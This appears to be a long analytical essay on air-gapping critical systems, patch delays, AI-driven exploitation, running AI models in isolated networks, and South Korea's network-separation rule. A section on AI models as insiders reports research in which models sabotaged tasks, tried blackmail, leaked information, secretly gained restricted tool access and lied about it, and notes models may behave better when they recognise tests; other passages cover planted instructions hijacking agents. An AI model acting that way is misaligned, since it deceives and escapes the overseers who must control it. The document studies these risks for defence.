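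Verizon and the credit-rating agency Moody's have measured how long repairs take in total, but their headline figures don't divide the delay between these steps. MLNavigator's *Offline AI Deployment Changes the Threat Model, Not the Need for Discipline* (2026) describes a similar sequence, but as opinion and without measurements. The days in the table are therefore invented. They assume that an employee collects updates once a month, so the average update waits 15 days, and that the dairy stops the line every two months, which adds an average of 30 more.

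| Part of the delay | Customer database, connected | Pasteurising line, connected | Pasteurising line, air-gapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for the monthly collection | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Checking, scanning and carrying | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Testing | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Waiting for a stoppage | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Installation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total days | 5 | 38 | 55 |

The air gap causes only 17 of the line's 55 days. Most of the rest come from the dairy's reluctance to stop production, which would delay repairs on a connected line too. The dairy could also shorten the 15-day wait cheaply. Microsoft releases its regular fixes on a fixed Tuesday each month, so collecting them the next day would remove nearly all of the wait for Microsoft's software.

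The labour may be a bigger burden for a small firm. If each monthly round takes three working days, the dairy spends 36 days a year on it, about a sixth of a full-time job. It also has to buy a spare controller. A power company could spread the work over hundreds of machines.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Delays in patching matter more now because attackers move faster. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the average time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives an estimated minus 7 days for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026*. A negative figure means that, on average, exploitation began before there was a patch to install.

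The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between the public disclosure of a serious flaw and its exploitation in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws. The two averages differ partly because they measure from different events and cover different flaws. A few flaws that spies used for months before anyone noticed can also pull an average well below zero.

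AI may shorten the interval further. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a way to exploit a flaw before the patch was public, starting from only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. A published patch gives agents much more information than that.

Owners are much slower to patch. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that organisations in Verizon's 2026 data took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, and that the median number of such flaws each had to patch rose from 11 to 16 in a year. Poireault's (2026) *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* gives medians of 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 for others, though Moody's data are from February 2026 and may be out of date. Verizon's figure may be lower because many of its records came from Qualys, which sells tools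 for finding and repairing flaws, and organisations that buy such tools probably patch faster than most. Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

They also have far more flaws to patch. Microsoft fixed 1,093 in its November release and more than 1,400 in October, up from about 100 a month a year earlier, and credits AI for much of the increase (Krebs, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Across all software makers, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026).

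Exploitation has grown much less than disclosures. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds while disclosures doubled. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 4.7 times as many Microsoft flaws as in 2025 but slightly fewer exploited ones, 21 against 23. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 said that discovery had exploded without a matching explosion in exploitation. Attackers may still catch up. One AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure.

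The surge in fixes adds less work for an isolated system than one might expect. Microsoft combines each month's Windows fixes into one package, so an employee carries about the same number of files whether those files fix 100 flaws or 1,000. Testing gets harder, though, because more of the software changes at once.

### What a longer exposure window costs

The average number of unrepaired flaws on a system equals the number that appear each year multiplied by the time each takes to repair, in years. If 50 flaws appear each year and the owner repairs each in 5 days, an average of about 0.7 are unrepaired (50 × 5/365). If isolation lengthens the repair time to 55 days, about 7.5 are unrepaired, eleven times as many.

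The effect of slower patching depends on what attackers can do with an open flaw. If harm grows in proportion to the number of open flaws, isolation has to cut attackers' chances of reaching the system more than elevenfold to reduce the owner's risk. But if any one flaw is enough to get in, extra flaws add little risk. When flaws appear at random, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%, with 5-day repairs and nearly 100% with 55-day repairs, so isolation only has to cut attackers' chances of reaching the system by about half.

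Real attackers can use some flaws and not others, which puts most cases between those two.

| Share of open flaws the attacker can use | Chance of a way in, 5-day repairs | Chance of a way in, 55-day repairs | Cut in reach that isolation must achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50% | 99.9% | 2 times |
| 1 in 10 | 6.6% | 53% | 8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 7.3% | 10.6 times |

Google's figure of one in 431 suggests that the bottom row is closest to the attackers of 2026, though a flaw that nobody has exploited yet may still be usable. If AI agents become able to turn most published patches into working attacks, the top row will fit better. Slow patching would then be a weaker objection to isolation, because connected systems would often be vulnerable too, even if their owners patched within days. Both isolated and connected systems would be in more danger than they are today.

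The elevenfold figure also assumes that attackers can exploit each flaw from the day its patch comes out, and that a connected owner finishes patching in 5 days. Changing either assumption changes the ratio a great deal. Every row of the table below assumes that harm grows with the time a flaw stays open, and every row but the last assumes that isolation adds 50 days.

| Case | Days open, connected | Days open, isolated | Ratio |
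| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 5 | 55 | 11 |
| Exploitation starts 7 days before the repair | 12 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Exploitation starts 3 days after the repair | 2 | 52 | 26 |
| Owner patches at Verizon's median | 43 | 93 | 2.2 |
| Owner patches at Moody's median | 87 | 137 | 1.6 |
| The dairy's pasteurising line | 38 | 55 | 1.4 |

Isolation could therefore set back owners who patch very quickly the most, and those who patch slowly only a little. The two medians probably understate the average number of days because some flaws stay open for years, and a higher average would make the ratio even smaller.

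Flaws don't appear at random either. If all 50 came in twelve monthly batches, an owner who repaired each batch in 5 days would have at least one unrepaired flaw on only 60 days of the year, or 16% of the time, while the isolated system would always have one. If one flaw is enough for an attacker, isolation would then have to cut attackers' reach about sixfold, instead of twofold, to compensate.

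Air gaps cut break-ins at the 1,000 hypothetical dairies fivefold, from ten a year to two. That more than makes up for slower patching on the pasteurising line. But if harm grows with the number of unpatched flaws, it doesn't make up for slower fixes to a database that the dairy could otherwise patch in 5 days. The real reduction is probably much larger for a dairy that only criminals would attack, and smaller for a power grid that a government is targeting. Neither calculation covers insiders, who may not need a flaw.

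### Updates as a way in

Each update that the dairy carries across could also bring in something harmful. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, software that many organisations used to manage their networks. Its American maker, SolarWinds, unknowingly signed the updates and released them from March. As many as 18,000 customers installed an infected update, and the attackers then went further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye exposed the campaign in December after investigating a break-in on its own network.

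The checks on an isolated network would probably not have stopped the malicious SolarWinds updates. SolarWinds itself had signed the files, so the signature was genuine, and the malicious code was not yet in scanners' databases. Testing is meant to catch updates that break something, and these worked normally.

An air gap would still have limited the damage. The attackers relied on a connection to control the code and to choose which of the 18,000 customers to pursue, and they pursued fewer than 1 in 100. On an isolated network, the code would have been present but the attackers could not have controlled it. An air gap protects much less against code that acts by itself, as Stuxnet did.

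Installing updates late protects an owner from some bad ones, because others find the problem first. A delay of one day would have spared the airlines CrowdStrike's faulty update. But the sabotage in SolarWinds' updates went undetected for about nine months, far longer than the dairy's 55 days. Software makers usually find accidental faults much sooner than deliberate sabotage, because the faults cause visible trouble.

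MLNavigator argues that with isolation, the risk of a compromised update is no longer continuous but arises at each delivery, and that bad code may then go unnoticed for longer. The owner can lower this risk by updating less often. If each delivery had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing in something harmful, the yearly risk would be about 1.2% with twelve deliveries and 0.2% with two. But with only two, each patch would wait an average of three months to be delivered. An owner would accept that delay only if late patches did little harm, which is the usual argument for leaving isolated systems unpatched.

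### Slower discovery

Isolation also makes intruders harder to notice. An outside security firm can monitor connected systems at all hours but can't monitor air-gapped ones live. Attack-detection software may also rely on lists of known malicious files and addresses, which go out of date unless somebody carries in new ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* warns that even the machines that scan removable drives may miss their updates.

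Outsiders often notice a break-in before the victim does. In the attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% the year before, according to Kutscher. In the other 48%, they learned of the attack from outsiders, which can include the attackers sending a ransom note. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days overall, but for 122 days in espionage cases. If the dairy could read the line's logs only at the monthly collection, an intruder would have an average of 15 more days before anyone looked.

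That extra time helps the intruder less than it would on a connected network, because many tools built to cross air gaps can't receive new instructions once they are inside. The intruder could still use the time to copy data or prepare sabotage.

The owner can monitor the line from inside. Industrial control systems repeat the same few actions all day, so staff can spot an unusual command without an up-to-date list of known attacks. Zorz's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Dedicated industrial monitoring systems detected 38% of the past year's incidents, more than any other method, and 43% of respondents gave budget as the main barrier to buying more.

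Connected plants aren't good at detection either. The survey found that organisations caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that only 13% of respondents claimed to see everything across their business and control networks. An air gap would therefore do little to reduce detection at a plant that nobody monitors now. A plant that relies on an outside monitoring service would lose valuable detection and have to replace it with its own staff, who are scarce. In the survey, 68% of practitioners said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risks.

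### Flaws that nobody can reach

Advocates of isolation can answer most of this by pointing out that a flaw does little harm if no attacker can reach it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that industrial owners have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move, and that they should concentrate on what attackers can reach. Patrick Miller, who wrote the paper, writes that exposure is one of four factors a CISA directive tells federal agencies to use in deciding which flaws to repair first, and the only one an owner controls. Miller is a consultant to industrial firms, but Rapid7's data support his main point. Of the 43 flaws it saw attackers begin to exploit, 34 needed neither a login nor any action by a user, so attackers could use them as soon as they could connect to the system.

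This reply depends on the air gap being real. If it isn't, a forgotten link, like the old mobile modem on the dairy's line, could expose years of unrepaired flaws. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated, and that industrial devices often share a segment with other company equipment (Kovacs, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, 2026). In another survey, 68% of critical infrastructure leaders couldn't see every device connected to their networks (Pogorelec, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026).

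Unpatched flaws also let an attack do more damage once it crosses the air gap. At 50 new flaws a year, a line that the dairy never patches has 250 known flaws after five years, and attackers may have tools ready for some of them. Malicious software on a technician's laptop could then use those flaws to spread from one controller to all of them. If the dairy has to reconnect the line, for example because the equipment maker insists on remote repairs, it will have to deal with all 250 flaws at once.

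A sensible owner would therefore patch different machines at different speeds. The computers that download and scan updates connect to the internet or handle files from it, so they need patches within days, like any connected system. Controllers behind a verified air gap can usually wait for the next planned shutdown, unless a flaw would let malicious software spread by itself.

The premise that isolation removes more threat than protection is therefore sound for the pasteurising line, as long as somebody keeps checking the air gap. The line would be patched late even with a connection, and isolation keeps out most of the people who could exploit the unpatched flaws in the meantime. The premise is much weaker for the customer database, which the dairy could patch within days and pay specialists to monitor if it stayed connected.

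## Running AI inside an isolated network

The best AI models run on computers that belong to their developers or to cloud providers, so an organisation that air-gaps a system can't use them there. It must either do without AI on that system, as Vaughan recommends for power grids and waterworks, or bring a model inside. Either choice could weaken its defences, because AI is becoming one of the main tools for finding security flaws and detecting intruders.

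Suppose the dairy wants an AI agent to watch its isolated pasteurising line. The agent would compare the controllers' logs with the maintenance records and warn the operators when something looked wrong.

### Ways to get a model to an isolated system

The dairy could download an open-weight model, carry it in on a drive and run it on its own hardware. No developer or government could then switch the model off, as the US government in effect did to Anthropic's customers in June. But the dairy's checks on software updates help less with a model, because digital signatures and malware scans don't show how the model will behave when it reads an unusual log entry.

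A large customer may be able to get a developer to install a commercial model in an isolated facility. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks, and that the National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models mainly to scan for exploitable flaws. A developer has much less reason to install its model at a dairy, since it would have to send engineers whenever the model needed replacing and leave a copy of its most valuable files on a small customer's machines.

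The dairy could also keep the AI outside the isolated network and send it the information. A data diode could pass the line's logs to a hosted agent, which could phone an operator if it noticed a problem. The dairy could also put a spare controller with no production data on the internet and let the best available agent search it for flaws. Employees would then carry only the repairs into the isolated network. An intelligence agency could do much less of this, because its AI has to read the secret documents themselves.

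### How far behind an isolated defender falls

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers do not release the files. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January.

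The gap is wider for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models for Epoch AI in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored 160, against 171 for the two best closed models, but warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, depending on the length of the task, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the gap was broadly unchanged.

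| Comparison | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| General ability, US models only (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
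| Simulated networks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| New simulated networks (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

Chinese companies make the Kimi and GLM models, so a utility or ministry that refuses to run Chinese models has to accept the larger gap in the second row.

An installed model also falls one day further behind with each day that passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its files came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Suppose the dairy chooses a model that is 6.5 months behind in cybersecurity, takes a month to test it and carry it in, and replaces it once a year. The model would be 7.5 months behind when the dairy starts using it and 19.5 months behind when the dairy retires it, an average of 13.5 months. Replacing it every three months would cut the average to nine months but require four rounds of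 testing a year.

### What the gap means against attackers

Attackers don't need to carry a model through a checkpoint or wait for anyone's approval. Some misuse the best closed models, as the 793 people and groups in Verizon's study with Anthropic did. Others can download an open-weight model on the day it comes out, including the one the dairy uses. AISI says users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* says these models are much cheaper to run. On the assumptions above, a criminal who always used the newest open-weight model would be about seven months ahead of the dairy on average.

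At the current rate of progress, AI models can improve a lot in seven months. Within a few months in 2026, OpenAI's models went from never solving AISI's Zero Energy range to solving it every time. A defender whose model predates that change may miss paths into its network that an attacker's model can find.

Even so, an older model can be useful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's stronger models during the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face also has far more AI expertise than most victims, so a hospital or a dairy may not be able to do the same with the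 model.

An attacker's agents can't work live on an isolated defender's systems, as they could on Hugging Face's. The gap between models therefore matters less for the pasteurising line than for the customer database. If the dairy air-gapped the database, it would give up the newest models for a system it could otherwise patch and monitor well. South Korea has run into the same difficulty and exempted some security AI from its separation rules.

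### Hardware and staff

Reliable public figures for the full cost of running AI in isolation are scarce, and firms that sell the hardware have an interest in making it look cheap. A model's size gives a rough lower limit on the hardware needed. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, or at least 12 graphics cards with 96 gigabytes each, not counting the memory it uses while running.

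If such a server cost $300,000 (an invented price) and lasted four years, the dairy would pay $75,000 a year for it, or $6,250 for each of the 12 people it allows near the pasteurising line. The dairy might also use the server only 2% of the time, while a provider that kept the same machine busy 60% of the time would spread its cost over 30 times as much work. A smaller model could read logs on much cheaper hardware, but it would probably be further behind the best models.

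Staff may cost more than the machine. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and sickness. The dairy could rely on the agent's alarms at night, but then nobody would be watching the agent.

### What the provider sees

Viggh and Tsagaratos argue for air-gapped AI mainly because of what cloud providers learn from their customers. They give the example of Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT. They also object to relying on foreign companies for intelligence and decision-making, and cite laws such as the EU's data protection regulation. Their concern about what providers learn applies strongly to defence and research laboratories, where staff's questions can themselves reveal secrets.

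Some of their reasons support a weaker measure than an air gap. A model on Samsung's own connected servers would also have kept the code away from OpenAI. Using a provider in the same country may satisfy a law about where data must stay. Prompt injection and hidden biases, which they list as risks of cloud models, can also affect local models.

An organisation that hides its questions from the provider also loses the provider's checks for misuse. Anthropic could identify the 793 hackers because it could see what they asked its models to do. If an employee of the dairy asked a local model to help steal the customer database, or a hijacked agent began to act strangely, nobody outside would notice. The dairy would need its own records of what the agent did, and someone other than the agent's users to read them.

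### What isolation does to the organisation's own agents

An air gap limits where a misbehaving or hijacked agent can send data and which systems it can act on, but not what it does to the systems inside the network.

| What the agent might do | On a connected network | Behind an air gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey an instruction that an outsider planted | Through any email or web page it reads | Only through documents that people carry in |
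| Send data to an outsider | Within seconds | Only if somebody carries out a file that contains it |
| Attack another organisation | Possible | Blocked |
| Gain more access than its owner gave it | Possible | Possible on any machine inside |
| Delete records or change a temperature setting | Possible | Just as possible |

An air gap helps a great deal with the second row, which matters most for the customer database, but it does nothing about the last row, the main concern for the pasteurising line. The safest agent for that line would be able to read the logs but unable to send commands to the controllers. The dairy can enforce that limit with or without an air gap.

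Isolation also makes an agent much less useful. The dairy's invoicing agent has to read suppliers' emails and reach the bank, so an air gap would remove the risk only by stopping the agent from working.

### AI models as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI model on a restricted network is a new kind of insider. Models on classified networks already have authorised access, and they may also be able to cause harm. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, tried to blackmail people, leaked information, secretly gained access to restricted tools and lied about what they had done. Models also make mistakes that could disclose secrets.

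The researchers acknowledge that models may behave differently in use than in tests designed to provoke them, though occasional odd behaviour has already occurred outside the laboratory. They call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. Most American rules on insiders still define an insider as a person, so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover the model those staff use every day. The researchers recommend testing models for the particular job and setting, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm when testing and monitoring fail.

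Comparing a model with an employee helps in deciding how much access to give it, but the two differ in ways that change the precautions. An employer can put a model, unlike a job applicant, through 3,000 staged opportunities to misbehave. If the model misbehaved in 1 in 1,000 such situations, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in all 3,000. Finding none is reassuring only if the tests resemble the real work and the model doesn't behave better because it recognises them as tests.

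Copies of a model are also much more alike than employees are. Suppose the isolated site with 400 staff instead runs 400 copies of one model, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of serious misbehaviour. If the copies failed independently, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 33%, as with the staff. If they all shared one fault, triggered by the same event, the chance of any failure would be only 0.1%, but all 400 would fail together. The average number of failures is 0.4 a year in both cases. The second case is worse for a waterworks, because its operators could cope with one bad controller but perhaps not with all of them at once. To reduce this risk, the waterworks could use different models for different jobs, or keep some controls that no model can reach.

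### An AI tool turned against its owner

An outsider who takes over an organisation's agent gains whatever access the organisation gave it. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of its internal AI tools to help them reach the funds. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

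The attackers spent five months preparing, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June an engineer on the team that manages the exchange's wallets downloaded a compromised tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September they approached a colleague who was looking for a new job and put him through several rounds of interviews at an invented company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. A coding test in the interviews infected his computer. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to move the money.

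Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, promised to cover all losses. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, leaving roughly $3.45 billion beyond reach.

The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer when they started using the AI tool, so they might have reached the wallets without it, perhaps more slowly. Running the tool on Binance's own servers would not have protected the company, because the attackers came in through an employee with legitimate access. The wallets they emptied first could not have been air-gapped, because those wallets need a connection to pay customers. Binance could have kept less money in them and barred the AI tool from the wallet developers' machines.

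The dairy faces a smaller version of the same risk. A criminal who takes over the bookkeeper's laptop also gains control of the invoicing agent. A rule that the agent may pay only known suppliers, and needs a second person's approval to pay more than $5,000, would limit the loss wherever the model runs.

Binance's experience also supports Vaughan's rule against installing AI on disconnected systems. An intruder who took over a capable agent on the isolated network could regain some of the control that the air gap takes away.

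### How developers and banks confine their agents

AI companies used isolation to protect their secrets before they used it to contain their models. In 2025 OpenAI kept sensitive work on offline servers to prevent leaks to competitors (Digital Watch, *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns*). On 23 October 2026 it announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models in environments without internet access (OpenAI, *Securing our frontier model training environment*). A week earlier, CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre had published voluntary guidance on test environments, which warns developers not to rely solely on AI to monitor the models they are testing (Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

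Banks can't take their agents offline, because payments and customers' accounts depend on network connections. Several large and midsize US banks have instead limited what their agents can access and how long they can run, and have increased monitoring, according to International Business Times' *US Banks Tighten Controls On AI Agents. Emergency 'Kill Switches' Under Review* (2026).

For most organisations, the banks' approach is better for agents that do everyday work, because those agents need a connection and their owners can still restrict them. The dairy loses little by keeping AI off its pasteurising line, since a hosted agent can read the logs through a data diode. Organisations that need AI to work on secret data inside an air-gapped network lose the most. A military can have a commercial model installed, but a small defence supplier will probably have to use an open-weight model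 that is half a year or more behind.

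## National trials of separated networks: South Korea, Singapore and Japan

In 2013, South Korea ordered its financial firms to separate their internal computers from the internet. Singapore did the same for its civil service in 2017, and Japan for its local governments after a breach in 2015. The rules required network separation, not air gaps, so gateways still joined the two sides in many places. But they covered whole sectors for years, long enough for attackers to adapt and for staff to find the rules inconvenient.

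### South Korea's 2013 rule

In March 2013 a cyberattack paralysed the computers of several South Korean banks and broadcasters, and the government blamed North Korea. Regulators introduced the separation rule the same year. The rule requires financial firms to physically separate internet-connected business networks from internal systems that handle customer and transaction data, according to The Investor.

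Under this rule, a bank's loan officer might use one computer for web searches and another for customers' accounts. An attacker who infects the first has no direct path to the second. The bank can still offer online banking because customers' requests pass through gateways it controls, and it can open similar gateways for other outsiders if its business needs them.

The rule did little to stop people who already had access. In January 2014 prosecutors announced that a credit bureau employee, who was working on fraud detection for three card companies, had copied data on about 20 million people onto USB drives. Separation can also fail through a mistake, as when one server connected the military's intranet to the internet.

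Network separation became more of a burden for firms as software moved to the cloud. Asiae's *Increased Use of Generative AI in Financial Sector... Authorities Announce Roadmap* reports complaints that separation made work inefficient, hindered research and development, and prevented firms from using new technology. Most generative AI runs in the cloud, so the rule kept firms from using much of it.

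### Exemptions for AI in defence

In August 2024 the Financial Services Commission, which regulates the sector, published a plan to loosen the rule gradually. Firms could apply to use generative AI in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends a rule for approved trials. The plan also expanded the permitted uses of cloud software from documents and personnel records to security and customer management. In the longer term, the Commission wanted a law that would let firms choose their own protections and make them responsible for the results.

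By January 2026, 32 firms had permission to run 85 cloud programs. The Financial Services Commission then proposed permanently exempting such software from the network separation rule, except where it handles personal identification or credit information (*Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry*, 2026).

The Financial Services Commission moved faster because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws. Its *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) set out an emergency exemption in May. Selected firms would get a one-year no-action letter, a promise that the regulator would not penalise them for breaking the separation rule. The letter covered only AI and cloud software used for defence. In return, firms had to put other controls in place and report their findings to the government.

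Forty-nine firms were eligible, each with at least 10 trillion won (about $7.5 billion) in assets and 1,000 regular staff. Only 20 applied, and ten got letters in June. Lawmaker Park Min-kyu blamed the low interest on the one-year limit, which gave firms little reason to pay for new systems, according to 도 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*.

For a second round, the Financial Services Commission lowered the thresholds to 2 trillion won and 300 staff and admitted electronic payment firms (*Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026). That made 75 firms eligible to apply for up to 15 places. 임 (2026), in *금융권 망분리 테스트 신청 문턱 낮췄지만 또 '대형사 우위'*, quotes a supervisory official who expected large firms to have an advantage because they had already used AI more.

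The first test gave the regulator some encouragement. Financial News' *Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026) reports that the models searched millions to tens of millions of lines of code within hours, and did equally well for experienced and inexperienced users. The flaws they found were unlikely to lead to immediate break-ins, because the firms had other defences. The interim review doesn't show how much of this a firm could have done with a model inside its own network, though such a model would probably have been several months behind the best.

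### The attacks of October 2026

Shinhan Bank disclosed a breach on 1 October, and by 5 October seven financial firms had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people. The leaked data included names, contact details, resident registration numbers, annual income and loan limits, according to Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, the open-source testing program that criminals had adopted over the summer, on a server the attackers are thought to have used.

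The systems the attackers entered matter more here than the number of firms they hit. 이 (2026), in *[금융 보안 비상③] 업무망 전수점검⋯은행권 인증·접근통제 '수술'*, identifies those systems for four of the seven firms.

| Firm | Reported leak | System the attackers entered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shinhan Bank | About 25,000 customers | Lookup service for outside loan agents |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 customers | Mobile work system for staff |
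| Hana Bank | 89 customers | Sales-support system |
| BNK Busan Bank | Contract developers' details | Web page tied to a mobile sales system for staff |
| Yegaram Savings Bank | About 40,000 records | Early reports gave no details |
| Welcome Savings Bank, Hyundai Capital | Most of the remainder | Early reports gave no details |

All four known systems accepted connections from outside, and none was a core banking system. Loan agents work outside the bank and have to look up applicants, so Shinhan had to give them some path to its customers' data. The separation rule left that path open. The attacks on these four banks therefore show a limit to what separation covered, but they are not evidence that a separated system was breached. On 4 October a senior financial official likewise said that the rule had little direct connection with the leaks.

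This conclusion is less certain for the other three firms. Yegaram alone accounts for about 60% of the people affected, if each of its records belongs to a different person. Park reports that the attackers generally tried less-protected entry points instead of core networks, but that describes the whole campaign and doesn't establish what happened at Yegaram.

The campaign grew, and by 3 November the regulator had counted 40 incidents at 37 firms, with more than 470,000 records exposed and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). The stolen money belonged to some smaller brokerages, insurers and online finance businesses, not to their customers. At those firms the attackers evidently reached something that could move money, so the reassuring pattern at the four banks may not hold for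 all 37 firms. The regulator also said that no names or national identification numbers had leaked, which contradicts what officials and banks had said in October.

Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, reports that regulators found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed by 8 October. Common ones were missing patches, unsupported software, no round-the-clock monitoring, and weak login checks on systems open to outsiders. The smaller payment and online investment firms had more of these problems than others, which points to a lack of staff and money, though some firms may have neglected patching because they trusted separation to protect them.

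Customers may also have reacted to the breaches. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3% in the 11 days after 30 September, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). But two of those banks had reported no leak, and demand deposits fluctuate for many reasons, so the breaches may explain only part of the drop.

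### Pausing, then replacing the rule

The Commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, said on 4 October that firms urgently needed AI to defend themselves against AI. Two days later the Commission shelved its announcement of the second round of exemptions, which it had planned for 7 October. 박 and 조 (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절 [AI 해킹 후폭풍]*, suggest that officials hesitated partly because Shinhan and Hana had been in the first round.

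On 5 November Lee announced that the regulator would replace the whole rule in phases. A task force is to produce a plan by the first quarter of 2027. It will work out how to grade protection by the importance of the data, what chief executives and security chiefs are responsible for, and how to keep services running after a break-in. The firms best able to manage the risk will go first. The Commission will also make the temporary exemption for security AI permanent, according to 손 (2026), in *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다*.

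Reports conflict about the second round. *'망분리 예외' 국민은행 탈락...농협·기업은행 선정* (서, 2026) reported on 6 November that the regulator had chosen NongHyup Bank and the Industrial Bank of Korea and left out KB Kookmin, but the Korea Times said the same day that the selection had yet to begin. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026) reported that by 1 December the Commission was describing the change more narrowly, as an exemption from the rule only for firms with advanced security.

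On 9 November the state-run Financial Security Institute, which helps to assess firms' defences, detected another breach, this time of the website it uses for those assessments. The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026) says the leak may include what firms had submitted about their own security. If regulators replace a single rule for all firms with individual assessments, they will hold more such information, and one break-in could expose the weak points of many firms.

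### Meeting AI with AI, or keeping the barrier

Regulators argue that attackers now search for weaknesses faster than staff can, so firms need comparable tools, and most of the best ones are outside the separated network. Park Min-kyu told the National Assembly that savings banks have only about six security staff each on average. For a team that small, a rule that blocks outside AI may remove more protection than it adds. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, agrees that firms can't cope alone. He proposes a national system in which AI would continuously check users' behaviour and adjust their access (Lee (2026), in *[INTERVIEW] Fines won't fix problem*).

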